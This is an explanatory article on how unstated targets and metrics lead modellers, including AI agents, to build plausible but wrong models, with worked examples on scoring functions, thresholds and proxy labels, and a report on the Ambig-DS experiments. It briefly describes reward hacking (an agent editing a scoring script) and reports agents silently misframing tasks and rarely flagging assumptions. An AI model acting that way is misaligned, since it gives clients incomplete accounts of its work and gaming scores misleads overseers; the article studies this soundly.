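# Ambiguous goals in delegated machine-learning work: how an unstated metric or target produces a plausible but wrong model

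## What a client's request leaves open

In much machine-learning work, a client (the person or organisation that will use the model) sets a goal and supplies a dataset, and a modeller builds the model. The modeller can be a human data scientist or an AI agent, which here means a language model that writes and runs code over many steps to finish a task. Clients usually state goals in business terms ("reduce cancellations", "find promising applicants"), which seldom specify what quantity the model should predict or how to score its predictions. Somebody must decide both before training can start. If the client hasn't, the modeller does, often without mentioning it, and the resulting model can run and test well but fail to serve the client's goal.

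### One request, several models

Suppose a telephone company gives a modeller three years of account records and asks them to "predict which customers we should call". The company's retention staff call customers and offer them a discount to stay. One model that fits the request estimates which customers will leave. Another estimates which customers would leave if left alone but stay after a call. A third estimates which customers are worth most to the company, on the theory that it should look after them first.

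Marketing researchers know the problem well. In *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management*, Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues (2017) treated "who is at risk?" and "whom do we target?" as separate questions, and complained that academics had spent far too much effort on predicting churn (customers leaving). The customers at highest risk may be so fed up that no offer will keep them. Better targets are customers who might leave but whom a call would persuade to stay, though even some of those cost more to keep than they will ever bring in. *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) uses "lost causes" for customers who leave whatever the company does and "sleeping dogs" for those who leave because of the call, perhaps because they had already been thinking of cancelling.

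Some invented figures show how far apart the models can land.

| Customer | Chance of leaving without a call | Chance of leaving after a call | Value to the company if the customer stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 90% | 88% | $200 |
| Brook | 40% | 15% | $300 |
| Costa | 10% | 20% | $2,000 |
| Dunn | 30% | 20% | $1,000 |

Adams has the highest risk of leaving, though a call would barely reduce it. A call makes the most difference for Brook, whose risk drops by 25 percentage points. Costa is worth the most but is a sleeping dog, because a call doubles the chance of losing that customer. A finance director might multiply the effect of the call by the customer's value, which puts Dunn first at 0.10 × $1,000 = $100, against 0.25 × $300 = $75 for Brook. Each of the four customers therefore comes first in one ranking, and a request for "which customers we should call" doesn't specify which ranking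 to use.

Even "who will leave" needs a definition. A subscriber who cancels has clearly left, but a prepaid customer just stops buying, so the modeller has to decide how long without a purchase counts as leaving. Ascarza and colleagues suggest dividing the time since the last purchase by the customer's usual gap between purchases. If two customers last bought six months ago, the one who usually buys yearly scores 6/12 = 0.5, which is unremarkable, while the one who usually buys monthly scores 6/1 = 6, which should worry the company.

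### The choices inside a modelling task

The prediction target is the quantity the model learns to predict. For the telephone company, it could be whether an account closes within 90 days, how much a call changes the chance that it closes, or next year's revenue from the customer.

The metric is the formula that turns predictions and true outcomes into a score. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is a familiar metric, but it is poorly suited to predicting which customers will leave. In a churn-prediction tournament that Ascarza and colleagues describe, about 2% of customers left. A model that predicted "stays" for everyone would be about 98% accurate on such data but wouldn't help a retention team decide whom to call. The tournament instead reported lift, which is the departure rate among the tenth of customers the model ranks riskiest, divided by the overall departure rate.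 Lift averaged about 2.1, so about 4% of that top tenth left. The models did better than chance, but about 96 of every 100 people on the resulting call list were going to stay.

Output form is what the model must return, such as a probability, a yes/no label or a ranking. A team that can make 500 calls a week needs only a ranking, but one that weighs the cost of each discount against the expected saving needs well-calibrated probabilities.

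The target, metric and output form make up the framing, the set of choices that turns a goal into a definite modelling task. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way and adds further choices, such as which columns will be available at prediction time and whether the modeller may use outside data. It defines a task as ambiguous if more than one framing remains plausible after the modeller has looked at both the request and the data. The data can narrow the options, since sometimes only one column could serve as the target.

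The telephone company's data probably make the problem worse. They include a closing date for every lost account but don't show whether the customer would have stayed after a call, because nobody can observe the same customer both called and left alone. Estimating the effect of a call requires records of a past campaign, ideally one in which the company chose at random whom to call. Without those records, the closing date becomes a proxy, a recorded quantity used as the target in place of one that nobody measured. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, a paper based on fieldwork inside a corporate data-science team, give hiring as an example. An employer who wants "good" sales staff cannot measure personability and settles for predicted sales figures, because sales figures are easy to monitor.

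A proxy is often the sensible choice. The trouble starts when the client does not know that there is one.

The metric can lead to the wrong model in the same way. If the retention desk reports the share of called customers who stayed, then according to *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* a plain predictive model is best for the desk, even though the company wants to lower churn. Taken literally, that measure favours calling customers who never meant to leave.

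### How a modelling benchmark works

Most measurements of how well AI agents build models come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with known answers. Two of them, DSBench and MLE-bench, take their modelling tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. A Kaggle organiser publishes data and a metric, contestants upload predictions, and a leaderboard ranks the predictions by that metric.

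In the agent version, the agent receives a written description, training data with answers, and test data without them. It trains a model and writes its predictions for the test data to a submission file. An evaluator, which is a program or procedure, then scores the predictions by comparing them with the hidden answers.

Jing, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *DSBench*, assembled 74 such tasks. Kaggle's own test answers are out of reach, so they split each competition's original training data 8:2 and hid the answers to the smaller part. The agent also gets a sample submission file that shows the required layout. They score two things separately. Task Success Rate records whether the agent produced a submission file without bugs within a fixed number of steps. The quality of the predictions is a different number, calculated with the competition's own metric, and the tasks use 18 metrics between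 them. An error in dollars and a percentage of right answers have no meaningful average, so the scores need rescaling first:

$$\text{Relative Performance Gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(\frac{p_i-b_i}{g_i-b_i},\,0\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of competitions, $p_i$ the agent's score on competition $i$, $b_i$ the score of a simple baseline and $g_i$ the highest score for that competition. An agent that matches the baseline gets 0, and one that matches the highest score gets 1.

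For *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) screened 586 competitions by hand and kept 75. Each comes with a description, data, grading code and a snapshot of the human leaderboard, and an agent has up to 24 hours to produce a file. The main result is the share of attempts that would have won a medal against the human entrants. While it works, the agent can send its file to a local validation server any number of times. The server confirms that the file is valid or returns an error message, but never gives a score.

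A valid submission is a predictions file that the evaluator can read and score, whatever the score. Validity is a low standard. When Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o inside three scaffolds (software that lets a language model take actions), it made valid submissions in 54.9%, 52.0% and 44.3% of attempts and won medals in 8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8%. Those results are two years old, and agents have since mostly met the standard. *The FM Agent* (2025) reported a near-perfect rate of valid submissions on the same benchmark. A file can be valid even with no real modelling behind it, for instance if it repeats one constant or copies a baseline, which is called a degenerate submission.

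In both benchmarks, Kaggle's organisers had already chosen the target, the metric and the file layout. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can carry out a task someone else has defined, but only weak evidence of how well it can make those choices itself.

### Three things that "passing" can mean

People say that a model "passed" when the file is valid or when the model does well on validation data, which are rows that the modeller held back from training to test it on. A model can pass both checks and still do badly at what the client wanted.

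In the telephone company example, the modeller decides that "should call" means "will close the account within 90 days", trains on that column, tests on held-back customers and gets a good score. But the held-back customers are labelled with the same column, so the score measures how well the model predicts closures, not whether closures were the right thing to predict. The modeller delivers a clean file with a respectable score, and the desk starts ringing Adams.

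Silent misframing, which Stoisser and colleagues call "unflagged misframing", is building a working model under an unintended framing without telling the client that a choice was made. Not telling the client matters as much as the error. A modeller who writes "I took 'should call' to mean likely to close within 90 days; tell me if you meant something else" has made the same guess, but as a flagged assumption, a choice stated in the final report that the client is free to overrule. The model may still be the wrong one, but the client has a chance to notice.

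A formal evaluation catches a misframing only if whoever built the evaluator had the intended framing in mind. Benchmarks can catch one because their hidden answers contain the intended target, so a model that predicts something else scores badly. If a company builds its acceptance test from the same closing-date column as its model, the test repeats the model's mistake, and a model that predicts the wrong target more accurately passes more convincingly.

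Passi and Barocas make a similar point about labels. Police forces record arrests, and modellers use arrests as a proxy for crime, so the test data contain arrests too. When training and test data are wrong in the same way, they write, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes". That holds for any check that reuses the proxy, but a check that doesn't use it can still work. For example, the telephone company could leave a random group of customers uncalled and compare how many of them stay with how many stay among those it calls. Ascarza and colleagues already recommend this method for evaluating retention campaigns.

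### Problems that look similar

Reward hacking means exploiting a stated objective, as when an agent edits the scoring script to get a high score without doing the work. In a silent misframing, nobody stated the objective, and the modeller may be acting in good faith.

Coding errors and data leakage are mistakes in carrying out a framing. Leakage means the model trains on information it will not have in use, such as a "final bill sent" column in a churn dataset. A careful reviewer who knows the framing can find either mistake in the code and data. A misframed model may have no bug, so the reviewer would have to ask the client what the request meant.

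The word "underspecification" causes the most confusion, because it already has a different technical meaning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data. These predictors can behave very differently in deployment, and something as arbitrary as the random seed used in training can determine which one the pipeline returns. They found this even where the prediction problem fitted the application's goals well, so a client could specify the target, metric and output form in writing and still have this problem. Their remedy is to stress-test finished models on inputs chosen to expose the differences, which requires someone to know what behaviour the application needs.

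### The step that the manuals named and left open

*CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000), written for a consortium that included DaimlerChrysler and the software firm SPSS, set out a standard process for data mining, as the field was then called. The process has six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. Business understanding comes first because an analyst who neglects it may spend a great deal of effort "producing the right answers to the wrong questions". The guide distinguishes business success criteria, such as cutting churn to a certain level, from data-mining success criteria, such as a certain predictive accuracy. It also tells analysts to state all their assumptions, including the implicit ones.

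The guide says very little about how to get from the business goal to the modelling task. It has a couple of bullet points, one of which tells the reader to translate the business questions into data-mining goals, and a hint that redefining the problem may be wise. In the worked example, the business goal is to increase catalogue sales to existing customers, and the data-mining goal is to predict how many widgets a customer will buy, given past purchases, demographic details and the price. The guide doesn't explain why the model should predict this rather than which customers would buy more if they received a catalogue. Its sample business goal for a bank, to keep customers "by predicting when they are prone to move to a competitor", has the same gap, because a prediction alone doesn't keep customers. Passi and Barocas call the conversion step "underspecified in the extreme", which seems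 fair.

Most tests of AI systems have started after that step. Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Measuring Data Science Automation*, found that the available evaluations mainly cover activities such as building models for predetermined targets, and that only a few emphasize interpreting what a client needs. Of the fifteen evaluations of AI assistants in their table, one requires business understanding and none grades it.

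It is harder to estimate how much modelling work clients now hand over entirely to agents. Stoisser and colleagues wrote in 2026 that data-science agents are shifting "from co-pilots to auto-pilots", but they assume this shift rather than measure it. Their experiments do illustrate full delegation. An agent gets a prompt and a data package, works for up to 24 hours, and in the basic condition cannot ask anyone questions.

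## Theory: how the metric and the target decide which model is best

When outcomes remain uncertain, different metrics can have different best predictions. A modeller who has to pick a metric without the client's help can therefore submit the wrong number, even with all the knowledge about the outcome that anyone could have. If the model could predict outcomes almost perfectly, the choice would hardly matter, because the model would do well on any sensible metric.

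### Five best forecasts for one product

Suppose a shop wants a forecast of tomorrow's demand for a product, and the modeller knows the exact probabilities. Demand will be 0 units with probability 0.4, 10 with probability 0.3, 20 with probability 0.2 and 100 with probability 0.1. Statisticians call such a list of outcomes and probabilities a predictive distribution. The shop wants a single number but hasn't said how it will score the forecast.

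The table shows how five forecasts do on average under five metrics. "Stock cost" charges $1 for each unsold unit and $4 for each unit the shop runs short. Lower is better except in the last column. Bold marks the best result in each column.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Squared log error | Stock cost | Chance of an exact hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,110 | 17.0 | 5.71 | $68.00 | **40%** |
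| 5 | 965 | 16.0 | **2.51** | $58.00 | 0% |
| 10 | 870 | **15.0** | 2.88 | $48.00 | 30% |
| 17 | **821** | 17.8 | 3.72 | $44.50 | 0% |
| 20 | 830 | 19.0 | 4.08 | **$43.00** | 20% |

Each forecast in the table is best under one metric. The average squared error of a forecast $x$ equals $\text{Var}(Y) + (x-\mu)^2$, where $Y$ is demand and $\mu$ is its mean. The choice of $x$ doesn't affect the variance, so the best forecast under squared error is the mean, 17, even though demand is never 17 and exceeds it only 30% of the time.

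Under absolute error, raising the forecast by one unit adds 1 to the error if demand is at or below the old forecast and subtracts 1 if demand is higher. Raising it therefore lowers the expected error until there is at least a 50% chance that demand is no higher than the forecast. That forecast is the median, which is 10 here.

The same reasoning gives the best forecast for stock cost. One more unit wastes $1 if it goes unsold and saves $4 if a customer wants it, so the shop should keep adding units until the chance of covering demand reaches 4/(4 + 1) = 80%. Ten units cover demand 70% of the time and 20 units cover it 90%, so the best forecast is 20.

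Squared log error compares the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome, so it depends on the ratio of one to the other. Zero has no logarithm, so modellers usually add 1 to both numbers first. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, derived the best forecast for metrics of this type. For squared log error with the added 1, it is $\exp(E[\log(Y+1)]) - 1$, which comes to about 5. They wrote the paper partly because environmental scientists had been using and empirically testing such metrics without a theory of which forecasts score best.

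On a leaderboard that ranks by absolute error, a modeller who always submits zero would rank above one who works out the mean exactly and submits 17. In the absolute-error column, the average error is 17.0 for zero and 17.8 for the mean.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) found the same thing in a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knew how the simulation generated prices forecast the true mean each day. A "pessimist" who forecast 0.05 every day had a lower absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. An "optimist" who always forecast 5 beat them both on relative error, which divides the absolute error by the forecast. Gneiting then told the statistician each metric in advance and let her choose her forecast to suit it. Her absolute error fell to 0.86, and she came first or tied for first on all the metrics,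 although she knew no more about prices than before.

The best forecast depends on how the shop will use it. Given those costs, 20 is best for deciding how much to stock tomorrow. For estimating a year's sales, the shop should use 17, because daily means add up to the mean for the year, which is generally not true of medians.

### Consistent scoring functions

Statisticians call a metric that compares one forecast with one outcome a scoring function, and they call the summary that the client wants, such as the mean or the median, a functional. The two fit together if nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than the summary. Gneiting defines a scoring function $S$ as consistent for a functional $T$ if

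$$E_F[S(t,Y)] \le E_F[S(x,Y)]$$

for every predictive distribution $F$ under consideration, every $t$ in $T(F)$ and every alternative forecast $x$. Here $E_F$ means the average over outcomes $Y$ drawn from $F$, and lower scores are better. The scoring function is strictly consistent if only the requested summary achieves the minimum. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, provided that the variance is finite. Absolute error is consistent for the median, and the stock-cost metric for the 80% quantile, the level that demand stays at or below 80% of the time.

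A client can therefore define the task either by naming the metric, which lets the modeller work out the best summary, or by naming the summary and then using a metric that is consistent for it. Gneiting complains that forecasters and their clients commonly do neither. Someone requests "a forecast" and someone else scores it with whatever error measure is customary.

A customary metric can be a poor choice. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error, which divides the size of the miss by the actual outcome. It's easy to explain to a manager, but it strongly favours low forecasts. Suppose demand will be 100 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. A forecast of 100 is right nine times in ten and 900% too high otherwise, for an average error of 90%. A forecast of 10 is 90% too low nine times in ten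 and right otherwise, for an average of 81%. The best forecast under this metric is therefore 10, though I suspect few of those businesses intended that.

Some quantities have no consistent scoring function. Gneiting proved this for conditional value-at-risk, which financial firms use to describe the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Even if a client clearly asks for that number, no consistent scoring function can rank forecasts of it on its own.

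Naming the summary may still not determine which model is best, because several metrics can be consistent for the same summary. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) cites a result by the econometrician Andrew Patton that such metrics may rank two imperfect forecasts differently. For example, squared error and $y\log(y/x) - y + x$, a metric suited to counts, both have the mean as their best forecast, which is 17 for the shop's data. Relative to that ideal, a forecast of 10 adds 49 to the average squared error and a forecast of 25 adds 64, so 10 is better. On the count metric they add 2.02 and 1.44, so 25 is better. Real models are always imperfect, which is why Tyralis and Papacharalampous recommend specifying both the summary and the metric.

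This applies to training as well as scoring, since most training minimises an average penalty over past cases. Many regression tools minimise squared error by default, so a modeller who keeps the default has chosen to predict the mean, perhaps without noticing.

### Yes/no outcomes

For yes/no outcomes, the predictive distribution is a single probability $p$ that the outcome is yes. The metric determines what the modeller should do with $p$.

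If a false alarm costs $c_{FA}$ and a miss costs $c_M$, then answering yes costs $(1-p)c_{FA}$ on average and answering no costs $p\,c_M$. Yes is the cheaper answer when

$$p \ge \frac{c_{FA}}{c_{FA}+c_M}$$

Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so the probability threshold that maximizes it is 1/2. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general formula for the threshold when correct predictions also have costs or benefits, and uses card fraud to show that the threshold can vary between cases. In his example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves, it loses the full amount of a fraudulent transaction or earns 2% of a legitimate one. By my arithmetic, the bank should refuse a $50 transaction once the chance of fraud reaches 23%, and a $1,000 transaction once it reaches about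 4%. A fraud model tuned for accuracy would approve both until the chance reached 50%.

Other metrics depend on precision, the share of yes predictions that are right, and recall, the share of actual yes cases that the model finds. F1 combines the two, and with true positives, false positives and false negatives written as $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

The denominator of $F_1$ equals the number of yes predictions plus the number of actual yes cases. Answering yes for one more case with probability $p$ adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises $F_1$ only if $2p$ is greater than its current value, so the modeller should keep adding cases until $p$ falls to half of $F_1$. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this for calibrated probabilities, where events given a 20% chance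 happen 20% of the time. Since $F_1$ can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5.

The best threshold for F1 depends on the other cases in the batch. Lipton and colleagues imagine a case with a 10% chance of being positive. If it is the case most likely to be positive in its batch, the best answer is yes. In a large batch where every other case has a 50% chance, the best $F_1$ is about 2/3, the threshold rises to 1/3, and the best answer becomes no. They also show that a model with no information, which gives every case the same probability, gets its best expected F1 by answering yes to everything. In their case study, which assigned 26,853 subject labels to medical articles, labels the model had no information about could therefore be applied very widely.

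In *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues derived the best threshold for each metric in a family that includes these.

| Metric | Answer yes when the probability is at least |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1/2 |
| Total cost of mistakes | false-alarm cost ÷ (false-alarm cost + miss cost) |
| Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on yes cases and no cases | the share of yes cases in the population |
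| F1 | half the best achievable F1 |
| Precision | the best achievable precision |
| Recall | 0 |

The last row means that a client who cares only about recall will get a model that answers yes to everyone.

Two popular metrics, AUC and log loss, need no threshold. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) defines AUC, the area under the ROC curve, as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC depends only on the ranking, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. Log loss is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so confident mistakes produce a very large loss. Its average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so it favours calibrated probabilities.

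### A rare class

The differences are greatest when positive cases are rare. Suppose a maintenance team has 1,000 machines, of which 50 will fail next month, and a model sorts them into three groups.

| Group | Machines | Predicted chance of failure | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 32% | 32 |
| Medium risk | 400 | 4% | 16 |
| Low risk | 500 | 0.4% | 2 |

This model is useful because its probabilities match what happens and it ranks the machines well. A failing machine outscores a sound one 86% of the time, counting ties as half, so the AUC is 0.86. But no machine has more than a 32% chance of failing, so a modeller who assumes that the team wants yes/no labels and uses the usual threshold of 0.5 will label all 1,000 machines "won't fail". Those labels are 95% accurate, but they discard the ranking, so their AUC is 0.5, the same as for random guessing. The file is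 valid whether it contains probabilities or labels. One of the agents studied by Stoisser and colleagues made this kind of mistake on a task about pizza requests, producing yes/no labels when the hidden metric was AUC.

For the same model, the best number of machines to flag ranges from none to all of them, depending on the metric. For accuracy, the team should flag none. For F1, it should flag the 100 machines in the high-risk group, which gives a score of 2 × 32/(100 + 50) = 0.43 and a threshold of 21%. If a missed failure costs 30 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/31, or about 3%, and the team should flag 500. For recall alone, it should flag all 1,000.

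A model can have a poor log loss despite a good AUC. Tripling every probability, to 96%, 12% and 1.2%, leaves the AUC at 0.86 but raises the log loss from 0.143 to 0.318. That is worse than the 0.199 from giving every machine the same 5% chance.

Two models with the same AUC can differ in ways a client needs to know about. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, compares two such models. If the user can tolerate false alarms on at most 10% of negative cases, one model finds 80% of the positives and the other only 50%. A team with a small budget for inspections would care a great deal about that difference.

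Choosing the threshold badly can lower a model's score more than choosing the learning method badly. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) describes an artificial dataset with a rare class, on which the best F1 at any method's default threshold was 58.0%. Adjusting the threshold raised two of the methods to the theoretical maximum of 67.5%, but logistic regression stayed at 56.5% because its straight-line form couldn't capture the pattern in the data. A new threshold helps only if the model ranks the cases in roughly the right order.

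### Hedging against an unknown metric

The shop's modeller could answer all five versions of the question because they started with a predictive distribution. This suggests that when the client hasn't chosen a metric, a good precaution is to estimate the distribution first and choose a single number later. In 2001 Elkan recommended much the same for problems with unequal costs. He proposed training on the data as they are, estimating probabilities, and then using them to calculate which decision has the lowest expected cost.

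The common alternative is to change the training data, for example by duplicating rare cases until they make up half of the total. The model's predicted probabilities then no longer match the real population. If 5% of machines fail and the modeller balances the training data to 50%, a predicted chance of 50% corresponds to a real chance of 5%. Elkan gives a formula for converting the predicted chance to the real one, but somebody has to know to use it.

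*Omnipredictors* (2021) starts from the observation that someone who knows the true probability $p$ for each case can minimise any loss function $\ell$ (a metric on which lower is better) without returning to the data. They choose the output $t$ that makes $p\,\ell(t,1) + (1-p)\,\ell(t,0)$ smallest. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) extends the approach to numerical outcomes such as demand, where the modeller needs the distribution of outcomes or a shorter description of it.

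Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the guarantee for a trained model is weaker. An omnipredictor is a model $f$ such that, for every loss $\ell$ in a stated family, some conversion $k_\ell$ satisfies

$$E[\ell(k_\ell(f(X)),Y)] \le \min_{c \in C} E[\ell(c(X),Y)] + \varepsilon$$

Here $X$ is the information about a case, $C$ is a fixed collection of models and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for error. The omnipredictor is a single model that does nearly as well on each loss as the best model in $C$ for that loss. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) reports that efficient methods exist for all convex losses that don't change too steeply. Because the guarantee is relative to $C$, the omnipredictor may be poor if every model in $C$ is poor.

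A simpler version adjusts the scores of an existing model. The Pool Adjacent Violators algorithm sorts cases by score, calculates how often the outcome occurred at each score, and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scoring one has the lower rate. If four equal-sized groups, in order of score, had outcome rates of 2%, 9%, 6% and 30%, it would merge the middle two and give both 7.5%. The algorithm minimises squared error among adjustments that never reverse the original ranking. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that the result also does at least nearly as well as any other such adjustment across decision tasks generally, so the modeller needn't know beforehand how much each kind of error matters to the client.

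F1 doesn't fit that case-by-case framework because the best threshold for F1 depends on the whole batch. Good probabilities are still a sufficient starting point. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks cases in the same order as their true probabilities can achieve the best F1 with the right threshold.

Estimating a full distribution is only a partial hedge. The modeller must still choose one number per case if the evaluator accepts only one. Estimated distributions are also least reliable where data are scarce, and a client's costs often depend on those cases, such as the one day in ten when the shop could sell 100 units. But the modeller can keep the distribution and use it to make a new submission with little extra work if the client turns out to have meant something else.

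Evaluators could also hedge when they don't know the right threshold. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, reviewed papers from three research conferences and found that most used metrics based on a fixed threshold or the top few predictions. They argue for metrics that reflect the quality of the probabilities across many thresholds, such as log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability. They also offer a version of the Brier score restricted to a range of thresholds, which would suit a client who can't name an exact cost ratio but is sure that a miss is between 5 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

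### When the target is wrong

None of this helps if the model predicts the wrong quantity. Suppose the telephone company knows the exact probability that each customer will close their account. Two customers might both have a 90% chance of leaving, but a call would lower one's risk to 88% and the other's to 20%. Their predictive distributions for the recorded outcome are identical, so no conversion of those distributions can show that the call would help more with the second customer.

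For yes/no outcomes, simple counting shows how much damage a proxy can do. Let $e$ be the share of cases where the model disagrees with the proxy, and $d$ the share where the proxy disagrees with the outcome that the client intended. The model is wrong about the intended outcome when exactly one of these disagreements occurs, because if both occur they cancel out. If both occur in a share $b$ of cases, then

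$$\text{true error} = e + d - 2b$$

The overlap $b$ can't be less than zero or more than the smaller of $e$ and $d$. Therefore

$$|e-d| \;\le\; \text{true error} \;\le\; e+d$$

If $e$ = 5% and $d$ = 30%, then in a test set of 1,000 cases the proxy is wrong on 300 and the model disagrees with the proxy on 50. If all 50 disagreements fall among the 300, the model corrects 50 of the proxy's mistakes by accident and is wrong on 250. If none do, it is wrong on 350. The true error is therefore between 25% and 35%, but the error measured against the proxy's labels is 5%.

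More training on the same labels can't close the gap. A model that reproduced the proxy perfectly would have a reported error of 0% and a true error of 30%. If its true error was 25% before the extra training, the training would have made the model worse.

Proxy labels can also reverse the ranking of two models. The model with the lower reported error is certain to be better only if the gap between them exceeds $2d$, because the other model's extra disagreements with the proxy labels could all be cases where the model is right and the label is wrong. With $d$ = 30%, the gap would have to exceed 60 percentage points, which is rare between competing models.

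This is a worst case, and the true error is often lower. If the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the model's departures from it, the true error is $e + d - 2ed$, or 32% in the example. The proxy then ranks models correctly as long as it is right more than half the time, so a proxy with random mistakes can be good enough to choose between models even though it badly understates their error. A proxy is dangerous when its mistakes are systematic and a model can learn them, as when health-care cost stands in for health need and people who struggle to get care look healthier than they are.

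The bound also holds for numerical targets, with root mean squared error in place of the error rates. Using it requires an estimate of $d$, which the proxy data can't provide, so the client has to measure the intended outcome directly for a sample of cases. The telephone company can't do that for individual customers, so it would have to compare random groups instead.

### How often the differences matter

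The theory shows that an unstated metric or target can change which model is best, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. Sometimes the choice makes little or no difference. Gneiting cites a 1969 result by the economist Clive Granger for outcomes whose distribution is symmetric with a single peak. The mean, median and most likely value of such a distribution coincide, and the same forecast is best under any metric that treats over- and underestimates alike and is lowest for an exact hit. Similarly, a yes/no model that gives nearly every case a probability close to 0 or 1 will produce almost the same labels at any moderate threshold. The choice is more likely to matter when outcomes are skewed, classes are rare, one kind of error is worse than another, or predictors are weak. These conditions seem fairly common in business data, though this is only an impression.

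How often clients leave the choice open, and how often a modeller could settle it from context, also depend on people's behaviour and can't be derived from a formula. Experiments that remove the metric or disguise the target can measure what modellers do with an ambiguous request, but not how many requests are ambiguous. Stoisser and colleagues warn against treating their failure rates as estimates of how often such failures occur in data-science work in general.

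## Experiments that hid the target or the metric from AI agents

In *Ambig-DS*, published in May 2026, Stoisser and colleagues tested what agents do when a client leaves out the target or the metric. They started with benchmark tasks that state both, then hid the target in 51 tasks from DSBench and the metric in 61 tasks from MLE-bench. They scored the agents' predictions with each benchmark's original evaluator, so an agent that guessed wrongly could submit a valid file but would usually score badly.

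The experiments tested five agents, built on the language models Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the target was missing, the agents predicted the wrong thing in 39% to 63% of runs. When the metric was missing, 16% to 62% of runs ended in a valid submission for which the agent had either pursued a different metric or done no real modelling. In their final reports, the agents almost never invited the client to correct the choice.

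### Removing one piece of information

Hiding the metric required editing only the task description. In one MLE-bench task, the agent predicts whether aerial photographs contain a cactus. The original description states that submissions are scored by AUC on predicted probabilities, while the edited version mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". The photographs, training labels and layout of the submission file stay the same. The agent still knows to fill in a column called has_cactus, but not whether to use probabilities or yes/no labels.

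Hiding the target took more work, because column names usually reveal it. In a DSBench task about hourly bike rentals, the agent must predict the column "count". Stoisser and colleagues renamed it val_1, added an artificial column called val_2, and replaced the names of the weather and calendar columns with codes such as f_01. They also changed "predicted count" to "predicted value" in the description. The test data contained neither val_1 nor val_2, so either could be the target. In some other tasks, the true target was val_2.

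Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the edits, and language models and human reviewers checked them. Each edit had to leave at least two framings plausible without revealing the intended one, and keep the rest of the task intact. The choice of framing also had to change what a competent modeller would do. The researchers dropped 23 of the 74 DSBench tasks and 14 of the 75 MLE-bench tasks, some because they were too heavy to run and others because the target or metric was still obvious. In the remaining tasks, therefore, context couldn't settle which target or metric was intended, though in ordinary work it sometimes can.

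### Building a believable second target

The artificial column, or decoy, had to pass for a real target. The researchers wanted it to have the same values as the true target and be about as predictable, but have almost no relationship to it. A column of random numbers wouldn't have worked, because an agent would soon find that no model could predict it.

They took the roughly 70% of input columns least related to the true target, with a minimum of 4 columns and a maximum of 40. They put these columns on a common scale and added them up to give each row a score. Then they reassigned the true target's values in order of that score, so the row with the lowest score got the lowest value. Here is an example with five invented hours of bike rentals.

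| Hour | True rentals | Score from the inputs | Decoy before noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.3 | 140 |
| B | 30 | −1.1 | 12 |
| C | 85 | 1.4 | 210 |
| D | 140 | −0.2 | 30 |
| E | 210 | 0.1 | 85 |

Both columns contain the same five numbers, so their averages and histograms are identical. But they rank the hours very differently. Their rank correlation is −0.1, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

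At this stage the decoy is too easy to predict because the inputs determine it completely, so the researchers added noise. In classification tasks, they swapped labels between random pairs of rows. In numerical tasks, they added random noise to the decoy, then reassigned its original values to the rows in the order of the noisy values. They adjusted the amount of noise until a standard model predicted the decoy about as well as the true target. An agent that trains on the decoy will usually see a normal validation score because the rows it holds back also contain the decoy.

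The match was close in most tasks. The median absolute rank correlation between the true target and the decoy was 0.018, although the highest was 0.455. Their predictability scores differed by at most 0.02 in 29 of the 51 tasks and by more than 0.10 in seven. The bike-rental task, the paper's example of a hidden target, has the largest gap. Its true target scored 0.34 and its decoy 0.64, so an agent that preferred the more predictable column would have chosen wrongly.

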